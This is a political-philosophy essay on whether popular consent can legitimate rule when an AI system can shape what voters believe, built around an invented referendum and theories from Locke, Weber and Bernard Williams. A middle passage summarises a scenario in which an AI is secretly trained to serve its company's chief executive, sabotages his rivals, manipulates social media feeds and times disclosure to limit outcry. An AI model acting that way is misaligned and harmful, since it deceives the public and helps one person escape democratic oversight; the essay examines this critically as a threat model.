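# Whether consent can legitimate power when AI can shape what people believe

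## What consent does for a ruler, and what it assumes

Consent theories of government hold that a ruler has the right to rule because the people they rule agreed to it. The English philosopher John Locke gave the idea its best-known form in 1690, and people still rely on it when they say that winning an election gives a government its mandate. These theories assume that people make up their own minds before they agree. Rulers have long tried to influence what people think, through censors, sermons, schools and newspapers. A government or company that controls a widely used AI system can do so more precisely, since the same system can answer citizens' questions, choose the news they see and draft the speeches they hear. Whether agreement still gives a right to rule under those conditions depends first on what legitimacy and consent are.

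### Legitimacy, belief and obedience

Legitimacy is the moral right to hold and use power over others. Most sociologists instead follow the usage of the German sociologist Max Weber, who counted a regime as legitimate when the people living under it believe in its right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules, and cared about it because it makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit does. This descriptive legitimacy is a fact about what people believe, so a ruler can have it without having the moral right to rule.

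Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate does not mean that the public disapproves of it. The public can misjudge legitimacy, much as it thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more of these mistakes where automated systems make decisions, because people seldom re-examine an institution that has become part of daily life, because computation looks objective, and because owners keep the systems' workings secret. All three factors would benefit a company whose AI assistant is used by a whole country.

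Designers can also raise descriptive legitimacy on purpose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes a tool in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy question and a display shows them beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment with 181 participants, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. The purpose was benign, and learning why others disagree is a respectable reason for accepting a loss. But made-up experiences could raise the same ratings, so the ratings don't show whether the decision-maker had any right to decide.

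Skill does not give that right either. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a person who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does but still has no right to take it over. This matters because the most likely argument for handing a state to whoever runs the best AI is that the AI would govern well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related point about public opinion, that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full legitimacy crisis.

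Whether subjects have a duty to obey is a separate question. Locke thought that legitimate rule and the duty to obey came together, and many still do. But the philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a legitimate authority can change its subjects' moral situation without their owing it obedience. Kant held that subjects must obey even a head of state whose authority is no longer legitimate. So someone who denies that a ruler has the right to rule may still have good reason to obey the laws. The argument here concerns only the right to rule.

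### What consent changes

By consenting, a person gives another a permission or right that the other lacked before. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) starts with a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a car. The owner's agreement ends the traveller's duty to leave the car alone, so taking it no longer wrongs the owner in the way it would have. Taking it might still be bad if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car. Governments tax, arrest and conscript, all of which would be serious wrongs between private people. Consent theorists want political agreement to permit these acts, as the owner's agreement permits taking the car.

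Approval differs from consent. A car's owner may be fond of a traveller who takes it, and even pleased to find it gone, without having given permission. Likewise, a ruler can be popular without having anyone's consent, although some philosophers think popularity matters morally in its own right.

According to Renzo, people have this power over one another's duties because it lets them shape their lives by their own plans and lets others know where they stand. In politics, this reasoning implies that an agreement extends the control of the person who gains from it, rather than the consenter's, if that person also supplied the plans and beliefs behind it. The usual reason for respecting the agreement then no longer applies.

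Consent comes in three forms. Express consent is given through words, a signature or a vote. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, such as living in a country. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under stated conditions, and philosophers call it idealized when those conditions include full information or sound reasoning. Kant used hypothetical consent to test laws, holding that a law should be one that everyone could have consented to. Because nobody actually does anything when consent is hypothetical, it cannot be an act of permission like the car owner's, and its defenders have to explain what else it contributes.

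### Locke's argument and its unstated premise

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke argues that people are naturally free, and nobody has authority over anybody else by nature. A ruler's authority must therefore come from the subjects, since only they can give up their freedom, and no one can come under another's political power without their own consent. People have a motive to consent because life without government lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the force to carry out a judgment.

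Everyone who joins must agree to form the community, but after that the majority decides, since a body that needed unanimity for every act would immediately fall apart. The losing side in any referendum must accept the result because it agreed earlier to go along with majorities, and the winners' votes alone would not oblige it to.

Locke holds that only a "positive engagement, and express promise" makes someone a member of a commonwealth, and that this membership is permanent. A person who lives or travels there without making that promise gives tacit consent, and owes obedience only while staying.

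Locke also says when consent fails. A robber who forces a householder at knifepoint to sign away his estate gains no title to it, and Locke treats a conqueror who extracts promises from the conquered as the same kind of criminal. A usurper gains no right to rule until the people are free to consent and have done so. Some grants of power are void even if people agree to them, because nobody can transfer more power than they have, and nobody has absolute power even over their own life. The people also remain the judges of whether the ruler has kept the trust, and may take the power back if he has not.

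That last safeguard works only if the people can see what the ruler is doing. Locke is confident that they can. He thinks a well-meaning governor can no more hide his goodwill than a loving father can hide his, and he expects a long train of abuses to reveal a bad ruler's design. He says rational creatures can "think of things no otherwise than as they find and feel them". This assumes that people's beliefs do not come from whoever asks for their consent, and AI makes that assumption harder to rely on.

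Locke came close to stating this assumption. He held that a ruler breaks the people's trust by engaging the electors in advance and prescribing to them candidates whom the ruler has already won over by "solicitation, threats, promises, or otherwise", and that representatives who promise their votes before the debate cannot weigh the reasons on all sides. Yet he accepts other ways in which rulers shape opinion. He suggests that early peoples chose kings because their fathers had accustomed them from infancy to the rule of one man, and he finds no defect in that choice. The two passages seem consistent because these children had lived under their father's rule and found it safe. The assumption must therefore be that a ruler may not instil a belief separately from the conduct that would justify it. It cannot be that a ruler must have no effect on what people believe, since ruling well is a legitimate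 way to convince people that one rules well.

The usual modern conditions on consent do not address who shapes a person's beliefs. Stone and Mittelstadt, like most writers on the subject, require that consent be informed and voluntary, meaning that the person knows enough about the proposal and has reasonable alternatives. A voter could meet both conditions even if she learned every relevant fact from the candidate's own AI system.

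### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes several ways one person can have power over another. Alice, who wants Bob's company secrets, can threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options, or show him evidence that publishing the secrets would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and desires. Both count as power, but they have different effects on whether Bob's agreement means anything.

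Coercion is making people comply by force or threats, as when a governor tells civil servants that they will lose their jobs if their district votes no. Persuasion is changing a person's mind by offering reasons or information that the person can examine and reject. A finance minister who publishes the accounts and uses them to argue for a tax rise is persuading, however much the minister stands to gain, because opponents can check the figures. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, as when a campaign sends parents a made-up report of a kidnapping the night before a vote on police powers. A campaign that knows each voter's fears can also bypass their judgment without lying, by showing each one only the true stories that feed those fears.

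Locke's robber takes care of coercion. Manipulation is the hard case for consent theory, because the manipulated voter feels free and will say so.

AI can shape what people believe through conversation, in which an assistant answers a voter's questions and responds to their particular doubts for as long as they want to continue. It can also control what people see. Lazar points out that, for many people, search engines already determine how they find out about everything from vaccination to voting, and that social media companies use algorithms to decide whose speech to amplify. Even small effects can decide a close election. In an evenly split electorate of ten million, switching one voter in two hundred to the same side produces a majority of 100,000.

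The slowest route is through changes in what people want. If someone uses an assistant daily for years, and it presents handing over decisions as normal and sensible, that person might come to want less say than before. None of the assistant's answers would need to be false, and there might be no moment when the person was persuaded of anything.

### The referendum case

In an invented case, most citizens of a democracy use the same company's AI assistant. The head of that company asks voters in a referendum for lasting control of the national AI system, and with it control of the army and the administration. Sixty per cent vote yes. Half of all voters had discussed the question with the assistant beforehand. Nobody forged ballots or threatened voters.

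On its face this is express consent on a scale that few governments can show. Nobody was coerced, but it is unclear whether voters were manipulated. The assistant may have set out both sides fairly, leaned a little or lied, and the company's head may or may not have told it to. To have decided the result, it must have turned at least a tenth of all voters from no to yes. Only half of them consulted it, so that is at least one in five of its users, leaving turnout aside. Experiments can help show whether conversation with an AI changes that many people's minds, but not whether it would matter morally if it did.

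Locke would object to the proposal however many citizens voted for it, because it gives away power they could not later take back. A defender could add courts, fixed terms and a right of recall. That version is better, but it still leaves doubt about whether AI has shaped what the citizens believe, because at the recall vote half of them will ask the same assistant what to think of its owner.

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) describes a similar concentration of power, but with no vote on the question. It was written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears losing control to the government and secretly has the company's AI trained to serve him. Each generation of the AI passes this loyalty on to the next. By late 2028 the AI is writing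 his speeches and telling him what to post. It gives other ambitious people slightly worse help and sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. It also runs or writes the code for most social media feeds, where it promotes good stories about him and suppresses bad ones. A personality cult grows around him. An ally wins the presidency and makes him an adviser, and he ends up ruling from behind the president. The AI times the public's discovery of this to limit the outcry.

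The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. These are strong assumptions, and Kastner offers this as one of a few plausible stories that are about equally likely. The group's guesses at the chance that some chief executive becomes dictator through AI, provided that AI itself does not take over, range from 2% to 20%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could raise the odds of such a dictatorship by much more than a factor of ten.

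Kastner's executive is the easier of the two cases for consent theory. He has a great deal of descriptive legitimacy, but nobody authorized him, and Locke holds that someone who takes power by a route the laws do not provide has no right to it, even if the outward form of the state survives. The company's head is the harder case, having put the question to the people in a referendum and received an answer.

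There are four competing views of what that answer is worth. The first is that popular approval counts however it was formed, so the company's head may rule. *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a paper in political philosophy, supports this view in part by arguing that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its power over them. The second is that approval does not count if the ruler's own power produced it, a rule that the philosopher Bernard Williams called the critical theory principle. If the assistant produced the majority, the vote gives the assistant's owner no right to rule. The third view, which comes from Kant, is that what people would accept under good conditions can stand in for what they do accept, so its defenders would ask how citizens with sound information would have voted. The fourth is the sceptics' view that consent never grounded power in the first place. David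 Hume objected to Locke that almost all states began in violence, and held that any authority governments have comes from the good they do. A sceptic of this kind would ask how the company's head governs, and would care little about why the 60% voted yes.

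## The view that popular approval counts however it was formed

Suppose a reporter tells the yes voters in the referendum case that the company's assistant may have swayed them. They answer that they have thought it over and still want the company's head to rule. People who take approval at face value think this answer should settle the matter. Some hold this view because they think government by rulers people approve of is better than government by rulers they don't. Others mainly distrust anyone who claims the right to set the answer aside.

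### Two readings of Weber

Amanda Greene (2017), in *Legitimacy without Liberalism*, argues that subjects' belief in a state's legitimacy has moral weight, whereas most readers take Max Weber's account of legitimacy only to describe that belief. When subjects believe a state has a valid claim to power, its stability rests on what she calls civic alignment, roughly a match between how the rulers use power and what the ruled value. Such a state can keep the peace without much violence or intimidation, and its citizens are less likely to feel alienated from it. Greene's definition doesn't require justice, liberalism or democracy, so a state could be legitimate in this sense without any of them. One advantage is that political scientists can measure this kind of legitimacy without first agreeing on what a good society is.

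Greene went further in a 2019 article with Ilaria Cozzaglio, which Rossi (2024) discusses at length in *Critical Responsiveness*. They accept Weber's view that power may produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate. But they require that a ruler's use of force fit the community's values and its accepted grounds for rule, and that the subjects see that it does. Obedience out of fear or calculation does not count towards legitimacy. This standard is stricter than popularity, since a president who wins affection as a defender of religious freedom while secretly jailing worshippers would fail it. Neither condition concerns where the community got its values.

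Tamsin Shaw's *Max Weber on Democracy* (2008) starts from Weber's view that modern states are too large and complex for citizens to run. He expected voters without experience of power to respond emotionally. His solution was for them to elect a charismatic leader who would impose some purpose on the bureaucracy, though he assumed such elections would involve demagogy. Shaw argues that he reached this conclusion because he expected democracy to deliver a very demanding kind of freedom, modelled on the systematic self-control of early Protestants. Only a few leaders could have that freedom in a mass state. Without this expectation, democracy can have a humbler justification, which is that participation makes government "maximally responsive to the avowed values of a population". These are the values people declare, so philosophers don't have to work out what people really want.

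Shaw thinks the origin of these values can still matter. She suggests that liberals might independently hold that people's ethical commitments deserve protection from ideological manipulation. A defender of the company's head could use this division to accept a heavy fine for rigging the assistant while insisting that the result stands.

### Every belief has causes

Critics of both readings can still ask where the values came from. The usual answer is that everyone learns what to admire from sources such as parents, schools, churches and newspapers, and governments influence most of these. Even Rossi, who rejects the face-value view, grants that people routinely and often blamelessly believe accounts of their society that its own power structures produced. If only approval without such causes counted, no government would ever have had approval that counted. Withdrawing approval wouldn't count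 either, since disapproval has causes too. In the referendum case, the 40% who voted no also learned their values from parents and newspapers, and many may have used the same assistant.

The argument from causes decisively answers anyone who demands uncaused approval, but hardly anyone does. The important question is whether the causes of a belief have anything to do with its truth. A fuel gauge can read full because the tank is full or because somebody jammed the needle. Both readings have causes, but a driver should trust only the first. Voters who think well of the company's head after watching five years of good administration are relying on a working gauge, while voters whose assistant would have praised its owner whatever the record are relying on a jammed one. The argument from causes does not answer the narrower objection that this second group would have approved whether or not the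 ruler deserved it.

### The charge of elitism

That objection has to be about particular people, and the defenders of approval have their strongest argument here. A critic who tells a yes voter that the assistant manipulated her is saying that she does not hold her opinion for the reasons she gives. She thinks the company's head would run the hospitals better, and the critic attributes that belief to the assistant's manipulation. The critic is claiming to know her mind better than she does, usually without having met her.

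Someone whose approval is dismissed as manipulated will find it hard to prove the critic wrong. If she says that she feels free, a manipulated person would say the same. If she gives reasons, an AI assistant may have supplied them. Marxists call people's failure to see their own situation "false consciousness" and the ideas that cause it "ideology". Roberts (2024) complains in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* that writers use "ideology" for far too many different things. Nobody can answer the charge of being misled by ideology if the meaning of the word keeps changing.

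If the critic prevails, somebody else's judgment replaces the yes voter's ballot, and whoever chooses which ballots to discard can decide the result. Suppose that out of every hundred voters, the fifty who consulted the assistant split 35 to 15 in favour and the other fifty split evenly, which produces the 60% majority. An official who discards the ballots of everyone who used the assistant gets a tie. An official who discards only the ballots of users who voted yes, on the theory that the other users evidently resisted its influence, gets 25 votes for and 40 against. The assistant may not even have caused the gap between the two groups, because people who already admired the company were probably more likely to use its product.

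People with this kind of power have abused it. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to read a section of it, understand a section read aloud to them, or give a reasonable interpretation of one. White registrars judged the answers. Along with poll taxes and violence, the rule kept so many Black citizens off the rolls that in 1964 fewer than 7% of the state's Black adults were registered.

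France is a closer parallel, because the objection there was that someone else would influence how women voted. The Chamber of Deputies approved women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922. Senators from the anticlerical Radical party feared that women would vote as their priests told them. French women did not get the vote until 1944.

A party took power in Russia on the same reasoning. Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would reach only trade-union demands, and that a party of professional revolutionaries had to bring them socialist consciousness from outside. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly in November 1917, his Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote. Lenin objected that most people could not yet have grasped the meaning of the October Revolution when they voted, and in January 1918 his government shut the assembly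 down after one sitting. The political scientist James Scott and the philosopher Joseph Heath have both argued that what looks like false consciousness usually has another explanation, such as people's fear or the fact that acting alone would leave them worse off.

People with no sympathy for Lenin have also based arguments on distrust of voters. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Shaw quotes, argued that if leaders can fool the people step by step into something they do not really want, the people neither raise nor decide the issues that shape their fate. Weber argued for rule by a charismatic leader on the grounds that voters were incapable. His reasoning is awkward for those who defend approval in his name. He accepted approval won by demagogy partly because he thought voters were capable of little more, which is at least as condescending as telling them that an assistant misled them.

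The charge of elitism is now part of the argument about AI and elections. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the little-known Călin Georgescu came first with the help of a surge on TikTok. Its grounds included the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The court relied on declassified intelligence reports about coordinated accounts, which ordinary voters had little means of checking. Two months later the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Munich Security Conference that talk of misinformation looked like cover for entrenched interests that did not want someone with other views to win. Vance's government had an interest in saying so because it was fighting European rules on American platforms. But Romanian officials then barred Georgescu from the rerun, so voters who still supported him could not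 elect him.

### Berlin and the real self

Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in Oxford in 1958, explains how a well-meant concern for people's freedom can be used to justify ruling them. The argument starts with the appealing idea that a free person is her own master. Philosophers then divide her into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that merely wants things, and call the higher one real. Quentin Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty* in the London Review of Books, traces Berlin's wording to the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet. The danger comes when someone identifies the real self with something larger, such as a class, a church or a state. Whoever speaks for that larger thing can then say that the person really wants what she is resisting.

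Berlin accepts that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a person would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses. Rulers who do this can "bully, oppress, torture" people and tell them they are free.

An opponent of the referendum would be guilty of this if she announced that the people had really voted no, but not if she said only that the vote gives the company's head no right to rule and attributed no other wish to anyone. Citizens would then keep whatever say they had before, whereas Lenin's argument gave his party a power that the voters had just declined to give it. The distinction matters less when those who distrust others' judgment already hold office, as the French senators did.

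Berlin objects just as strongly to manipulation. He writes that when a reformer propels people towards goals that they may not see, the reformer treats them as objects without wills of their own. Both the head of the company and the critics can therefore cite him in their support.

### The popular tyrant

The face-value view is hardest to defend when rulers create their own support. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that if subjects' attitudes made a state legitimate, states could give themselves the right to rule "by indoctrination or mind control". He thinks the history of oppression shows that people often come to believe in the rights of those who simply hold irresistible power over them. Communist states employed ideological commissars to indoctrinate people. Aligica studies the commissar as an institution in its own right and finds that it keeps reappearing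 under different names.

Greene can exclude more tyrants than this objection suggests. On his view, subjects who obey from fear do not count, and neither do those whose ruler secretly betrays the values he professes. Shared values can also condemn some kinds of manipulation. Levi (2019) argues that Russian meddling challenged Donald Trump's legitimacy after his first election because Americans widely believe that elections should be free from illegal manipulation and foreign interference, whereas losing the popular vote did not, since the constitution allows for it. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, and that their merely believing in it is not enough. If the company's head secretly tuned the assistant, and the voters value a fair contest, the result fails by their own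 standards even if they never find out.

But this protection lasts only as long as the ruler leaves those standards alone. Suppose that ten years of using the company's assistant have led most users to think it sensible to let it guide their votes. The company's head would then meet both of Greene and Cozzaglio's conditions. A test of the right to rule should not be easier to pass for someone who manipulates people more thoroughly.

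Greene could reply that legitimacy is only one virtue among several, and that a tyrant whom people love may still be unjust. She could add that he uses less violence than an unpopular one. That is a real benefit, but it is a reason to prefer one tyrant to another and does not show that either has a right to rule.

*Legitimacy as Affirmation* tries to explain why approval would give a state the right to rule. Admiring a charity gives it no claim to the admirer's money. But the paper argues that a state by nature commands and coerces, so people who affirm their state because they think it just are affirming its power over them, and cannot coherently reject that power. The approval that counts is attachment to the system of government, which political scientists call diffuse support. Liking a leader or a policy is not enough, so a vote won by enthusiasm for the company's head might not qualify.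 In answer to Simmons, the paper also concedes that the origins of approval matter, because affirmation won by trickery, deceit or manipulation, like consent won that way, has no moral weight.

Writing about AI has the same difficulty. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines legitimacy as a matter of "recognition, not metaphysical correctness". It advises governments to earn legitimacy by having bodies the public already accepts make the rules for AI, explain them in locally familiar terms and let people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. It casts doubt on companies that imitate courts, as Meta does with its Oversight Board, because good procedure cannot explain why a company should have the power in the first place. If recognition were all that mattered, the company's head could answer that question by winning a referendum. But the paper also criticises opaque systems for preventing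 people from forming justified beliefs, which is a concern about the quality of people's beliefs as well as how many people hold them.

### Judging how people came to believe

Critics of manufactured approval need a way to discount it without reasoning as Lenin did. Their main proposal is to judge how a belief was formed and never its content, and Rossi's filter for beliefs about legitimacy is one version. Courts already do this. If a trial judge is the defendant's brother, an appeal court will set the verdict aside without asking whether it was correct or what the judge was thinking. In the referendum, the relevant facts are who controlled the assistant, whether voters knew that, whether they could easily hear the other side, and whether the assistant would have given the same answers if its owner had stood to lose.

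This answers much of the charge of elitism. The critic claims no special insight into any voter, and would have to object just as strongly if somebody had rigged the assistant to favour a no vote. Investigators could also refute a false accusation of rigging by putting the same question to a copy of the assistant thousands of times, changing only the name of the person seeking power. Nobody could do that with a priest or a newspaper editor. The investigators would need the version that was running before the vote, though, and the company has it.

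Still, the French senators' argument was also about process. They objected to who would shape women's votes, without having to say which opinions were wrong. Mississippi's rule did not mention opinions either. Someone has to decide which influences are acceptable, and people who dislike a result will be tempted to find fault with whatever influence produced it.

The remedy in France was indefensible. The senators denied the vote to the people who might be influenced and left the priests alone, and they decided the matter themselves although they expected to lose if those people voted. A fairer objection to the referendum would target the assistant. A body with nothing to gain from either result could annul the vote, bar the assistant from discussing the question, and let everyone vote again. The citizens would keep the last word, and if 60% of them said yes a second time, critics could no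 longer attribute the result to what the assistant had told voters during the campaign. But a rerun would not undo ten years of slow influence on what voters want, because they would bring the same wants to the second vote.

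## The view that approval produced by the ruler's own power does not count

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason for discounting even approval produced by such slow influence. His critical theory principle says that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. The name comes from critical theory, a tradition of social criticism with Marxist roots. Williams reached the principle by asking what states are for.

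### From order to justification

In his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) begins with what he calls the first political question of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. He takes it from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote with the English Civil War in mind. It comes first because people who fear that their neighbours will kill them cannot settle or even discuss anything else. No society answers it for good, since order can always break down.

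A tyrant can create order by terrorizing everybody, but people wanted a state to save them from terror. Williams therefore holds that the state must not become part of the problem it was meant to solve. It avoids this by meeting what he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand, which requires it to offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power.

Williams uses the Helots, whom the ancient Spartans held in servitude, to explain why a state must justify its power. In at least one period, Spartan officials declared war on the Helots each time they took office. The Spartans wronged the Helots terribly, but they did not claim authority over them. A state that uses force on people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back is claiming to be more than a stronger enemy, so it owes them a reason. More force cannot be that reason, because an enemy has force too.

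The reason must also "make sense" to the subjects as a ground for authority, given their history and beliefs. Everyone understands what a tyrant is doing when he rules by terror, but terror does not make sense to them as a ground for authority. A medieval king's claim to rule by the grace of God did make sense to his subjects in this way. Williams sees no use in telling them they should have been liberals, and compares doing so to imagining Kant at the court of King Arthur. In modern societies, he thinks only a liberal state can meet the demand, partly because people no longer believe the stories that used to justify kings and natural ranks. He tries to derive all this from the idea of politics itself, and objects to theories that treat politics as applied morality.

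### The principle and its test

Williams thinks it is obviously possible for people to find a justification sensible only because their rulers drilled them into it, and he draws the critical theory principle from this possibility. He sees a subordinate race or sex that accepts the story that it is inferior as an easy case. He admits that other cases are hard, because it is difficult to say when power has "produced" a belief.

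Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, discusses that difficulty at greater length. He is more interested in societies where the powerful sincerely believe the same story as everyone else than in clearly objectionable cases like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where rulers use conditioning and drugs. An example is a society whose priests teach that their rank is sacred, having learned this from older priests.

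Williams asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He does not think a belief is bad just because somebody's power caused it. Children go to school because adults make them, and a good teacher then holds their attention by powers of persuasion that he calls a benign form of seduction.

He describes how a disadvantaged group might work through this question. Suppose the villagers in a society of ranks believe that the ranks are just. They notice that they believe this only because people of higher rank taught them to, and that the teachers get their authority from the system of ranks. The teachers are therefore entitled to be believed about the system's justice only if it is just. The villagers look for some other reason to trust them, but find a good explanation of why the teachers would say the same thing even if it were false, because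 the teachers benefit from the system and were taught the same thing themselves. The villagers then have no reason left to believe that the ranks are just.

A pupil who thinks about her geography lessons in this way will keep her beliefs, because her teachers had no evident motive to make up the course of the Danube, and she learned in the same lessons how people find such things out.

Williams concludes that once the villagers see that their teachers had no real authority on the matter, they can say that the system is unjust and was unjust even while everyone accepted it. He limits this to cases where the believer learns that somebody's power is the sole reason she holds the belief, and that her holding it serves that person's interest.

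This test partly answers the charge of elitism, because the villagers do the reflecting and a critic only tells them how their beliefs arose. But few people carry out this exercise, so in practice somebody else predicts how it would end, and that prediction may be as self-serving as the French senators' was. The result also depends on which beliefs people start from. Williams notes that almost any belief would pass if people judged it only by the rest of their current beliefs. If they had to judge it by an outsider's beliefs, the test would just repeat the outsider's opinion. His villagers avoid both problems by moving in small steps from things they already accept. That works when they have some independent idea of what a trustworthy teacher is like, which they might lose over ten years with a single assistant.

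### Judges in their own cause

The villagers discover that their reasoning is circular. A voter in the referendum case reasons the same way if she asks the assistant whether she can trust the company that runs it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, uses the philosophers' term for this, epistemic circularity, which means coming to believe that a source is reliable by relying on that source.

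Rossi rests the objection entirely on circularity. He says the powerful should not shape culture in ways that make them judges in their own affairs. A child who learns that father knows best, in a household that father runs, has learned it from an unreliable source. Rossi compares this to a journal editor who knowingly lets a scholar review the scholar's own paper. The scholar may understand the paper better than anyone, and the review may be correct, but the editor would be reckless to rely on it because people who review their own work tend not to judge it accurately.

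This complaint is about reliability, so a critic can make it without first settling what justice requires. That is useful in a referendum, where voters disagree about justice.

Political scientists already measure support for governments, for instance by asking about trust or comparing public opinion with policy. Rossi would have them also trace where the supportive beliefs came from and exclude those that the government's own power produced. Sometimes the origin of a belief is plain, and in other cases its falsehood gives investigators a reason to look into it. South Africa's apartheid government justified itself with accounts of ethnic origins that historians and ethnographers could easily refute. Their falsehood did not prove that the government's power had spread them, but it was a good reason to ask why so many people believed them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines AI legitimacy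 in terms of public recognition. A measure based on that definition would need the same check before it could show that any company deserved its power.

After the filtering, Rossi leaves the decision to the people who live under the power, since they are best placed to know what it does to them. He likens his analysis to keeping their windscreen clean. The filter removes a reason for supporting an institution without proving that the institution is bad or that its supporters secretly oppose it, so it avoids the impersonation that Berlin warned against.

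Rossi accepts that this filter casts doubt on steep hierarchies in general, from states to families, because people at the top usually influence how others see them. He says he wants to find out how far such effects can be reduced, and does not expect to eliminate them. He leaves open how much distortion is too much. Without that threshold, investigators could say that press barons had made a country's elections a worse guide to opinion than its neighbour's elections, but they could not say whether its government had the right to rule.

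### Whether the principle needs a moral premise

Cozzaglio and Greene, in *Can power be self‐legitimating?* (2019), argue that Williams cannot justify the principle, because he needs a reason to reject Weber's view that legitimate rulers may themselves produce people's acceptance of their rule, and he has ruled out taking that reason from morality.

Rossi sets out three replies open to Williams. He could say that it is wrong to use power to influence beliefs, but that is a moral claim. He could say that people whose acceptance comes from power are not in a political relationship with their ruler, but that assumes his own idea of politics over Weber's, which is the point in dispute. Or he could say that a regime that produces its own acceptance has failed to answer the first political question. That is hard to maintain, because a country full of contented believers may be orderly.

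Rossi defends the last of these answers. He argues that people can't tell whether a state has solved the first political question if the state's power distorts how they see their society, and that warfare can pass for peaceful rule when enough of the losing side has come to believe in it. This is a good reason not to treat contentment as proof, but a weaker reason to think that the contented country has failed. An outsider whose view is not distorted might find real order and safety there, even though the state had taught the population to be grateful. Cozzaglio and Greene seem right that the idea of political order does not rule this country out.

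Williams may have been relying on a moral premise anyway. In *Truth and Truthfulness* he says the disadvantaged want freedom in its most basic sense, which is not being in another's power, especially a power they fail to recognize. Rossi and Janosch Prinz read this as a moral commitment that Williams had not admitted. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends him against the wider charge that the Demand itself contains hidden moral claims, and says the critics misdescribe the kind of judgement it involves.

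The dispute matters much less to consent theorists than to people who want a theory of politics without moral premises. Consent theorists can rely on Renzo's moral premise that consent deserves respect because it lets people run their lives by their own plans.

### People whom the state flatters

Aytac objects that the principle gives the wrong result even on its own terms. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against a minority. The majority come to feel that they and the ruler are the same kind of people, and so accept the ruler's justifications. He draws on social psychologists who found that people favour their own group even when the division into groups is trivial. The principle discounts the majority's acceptance because the ruler's power produced it, even though the ruler used that power on the minority.

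His comparison is with a police officer who arrests a violent man. Another citizen hears about it, feels safer, starts going out late and becomes careless about other dangers. The officer's use of force caused her mistaken belief, but it did not coerce her. Although Williams offered the principle as a way to detect subtle coercion, here it implies coercion where there is none. Unlike a censor, who knows what readers are missing, the ruler may share the majority's prejudice and so may not be keeping anything from them.

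Aytac therefore adds a condition. Acceptance does not count if the ruler's power is its only source and the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. The revised principle still covers a state that indoctrinates children in compulsory schools. It also covers a state that threatens newspapers into silence, because the state exercises power over readers indirectly: it leaves them with only its own version of events and can use this to steer them.

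He is right that the ruler has not coerced the majority, but their approval is still a poor guide to whether the ruler deserves power, because they would have approved of anyone who persecuted the same minority. His revision is suited to judging whether a state dominates its people, and Rossi's broader version to judging whether the people's approval gives any support to a claim to rule.

The state owes a justification to the minority too, and the majority cannot accept one for them. Aytac answers that the minority may have their own reasons for accepting the state, such as security or prosperity. If they don't, he allows that a state could be legitimate towards some subjects and not others, but this is little help to a ruler who claims authority over everybody.

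### Schools, and beliefs with several causes

Schools revive the objection that every belief has causes, since nearly every state educates its citizens and most teach them to respect the constitution.

Williams's contrast with geography helps with civics too, although civics is a harder case. A pupil who learns at school that her country's elections are fair may later see the governing party lose one and leave office, which gives her a reason for her belief that does not come from the school. A pupil who learns that the leader is never wrong has no chance to get such a reason. It also matters who writes the lessons. Where governments change, the ministers who approve a textbook have often left office by the time its readers can vote, so they are not quite judges in their own case. But the system of government still gains from lessons that praise it, so a sceptical pupil should trust civics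 less than geography.

Williams concedes that reasonable people can believe that every culture needs some mystification and that no lasting political order would survive if its members fully understood it. If they are right, every state fails this test. He answers only that we can still hope they are wrong.

Another difficulty is that most political beliefs have several causes. Williams's remark about the "sole reason" for a belief would excuse almost every ruler, since even a voter who has heard a thousand hours of praise for the company's head will usually have some small reason of her own. His formal statement of the principle requires only that power be the "basic cause", which is less strict but vague. It is more practical to ask how much approval would remain without the ruler's influence. A nurse who has seen the company's software shorten her hospital's waiting lists would probably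 vote yes unprompted, while her neighbour had no opinion until the assistant gave him one.

Nobody can sort millions of voters this way, but investigators might estimate the assistant's total effect on the vote. Suppose that before the referendum they had randomly assigned some volunteers to discuss it with the assistant and others to discuss the weather, and that the results implied the assistant had added ten points to the national yes vote. Subtracting those points from a 60% yes vote leaves 50%, which is not a majority. If 80% had voted yes, 70% would have remained. This method doesn't require judging whether any particular voter was duped. But it can't measure ten years of slow influence, because the volunteers who discussed the weather would have been exposed to that influence too.

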